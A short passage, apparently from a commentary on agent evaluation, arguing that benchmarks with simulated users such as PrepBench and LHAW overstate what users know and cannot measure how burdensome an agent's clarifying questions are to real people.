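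Simulated users also tend to have more information than real ones. In PrepBench, the simulated user can consult working code for the task, so it can answer questions about edge cases that a real client would never have considered. A real client might reply, "I don't know, what do people usually do?" The agent would then need to explain the options or show a first version, and a test with ready-made answers gives it little chance to do either.

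These tests also cannot establish how much a question burdens the user. In LHAW, the agent's instructions described the user as a busy executive, but the simulated user replied as readily as usual. The experiment therefore measures how an agent reacts to being told that interruptions are a burden. Researchers would have to test with real executives to find out whether 124 questions are too many.
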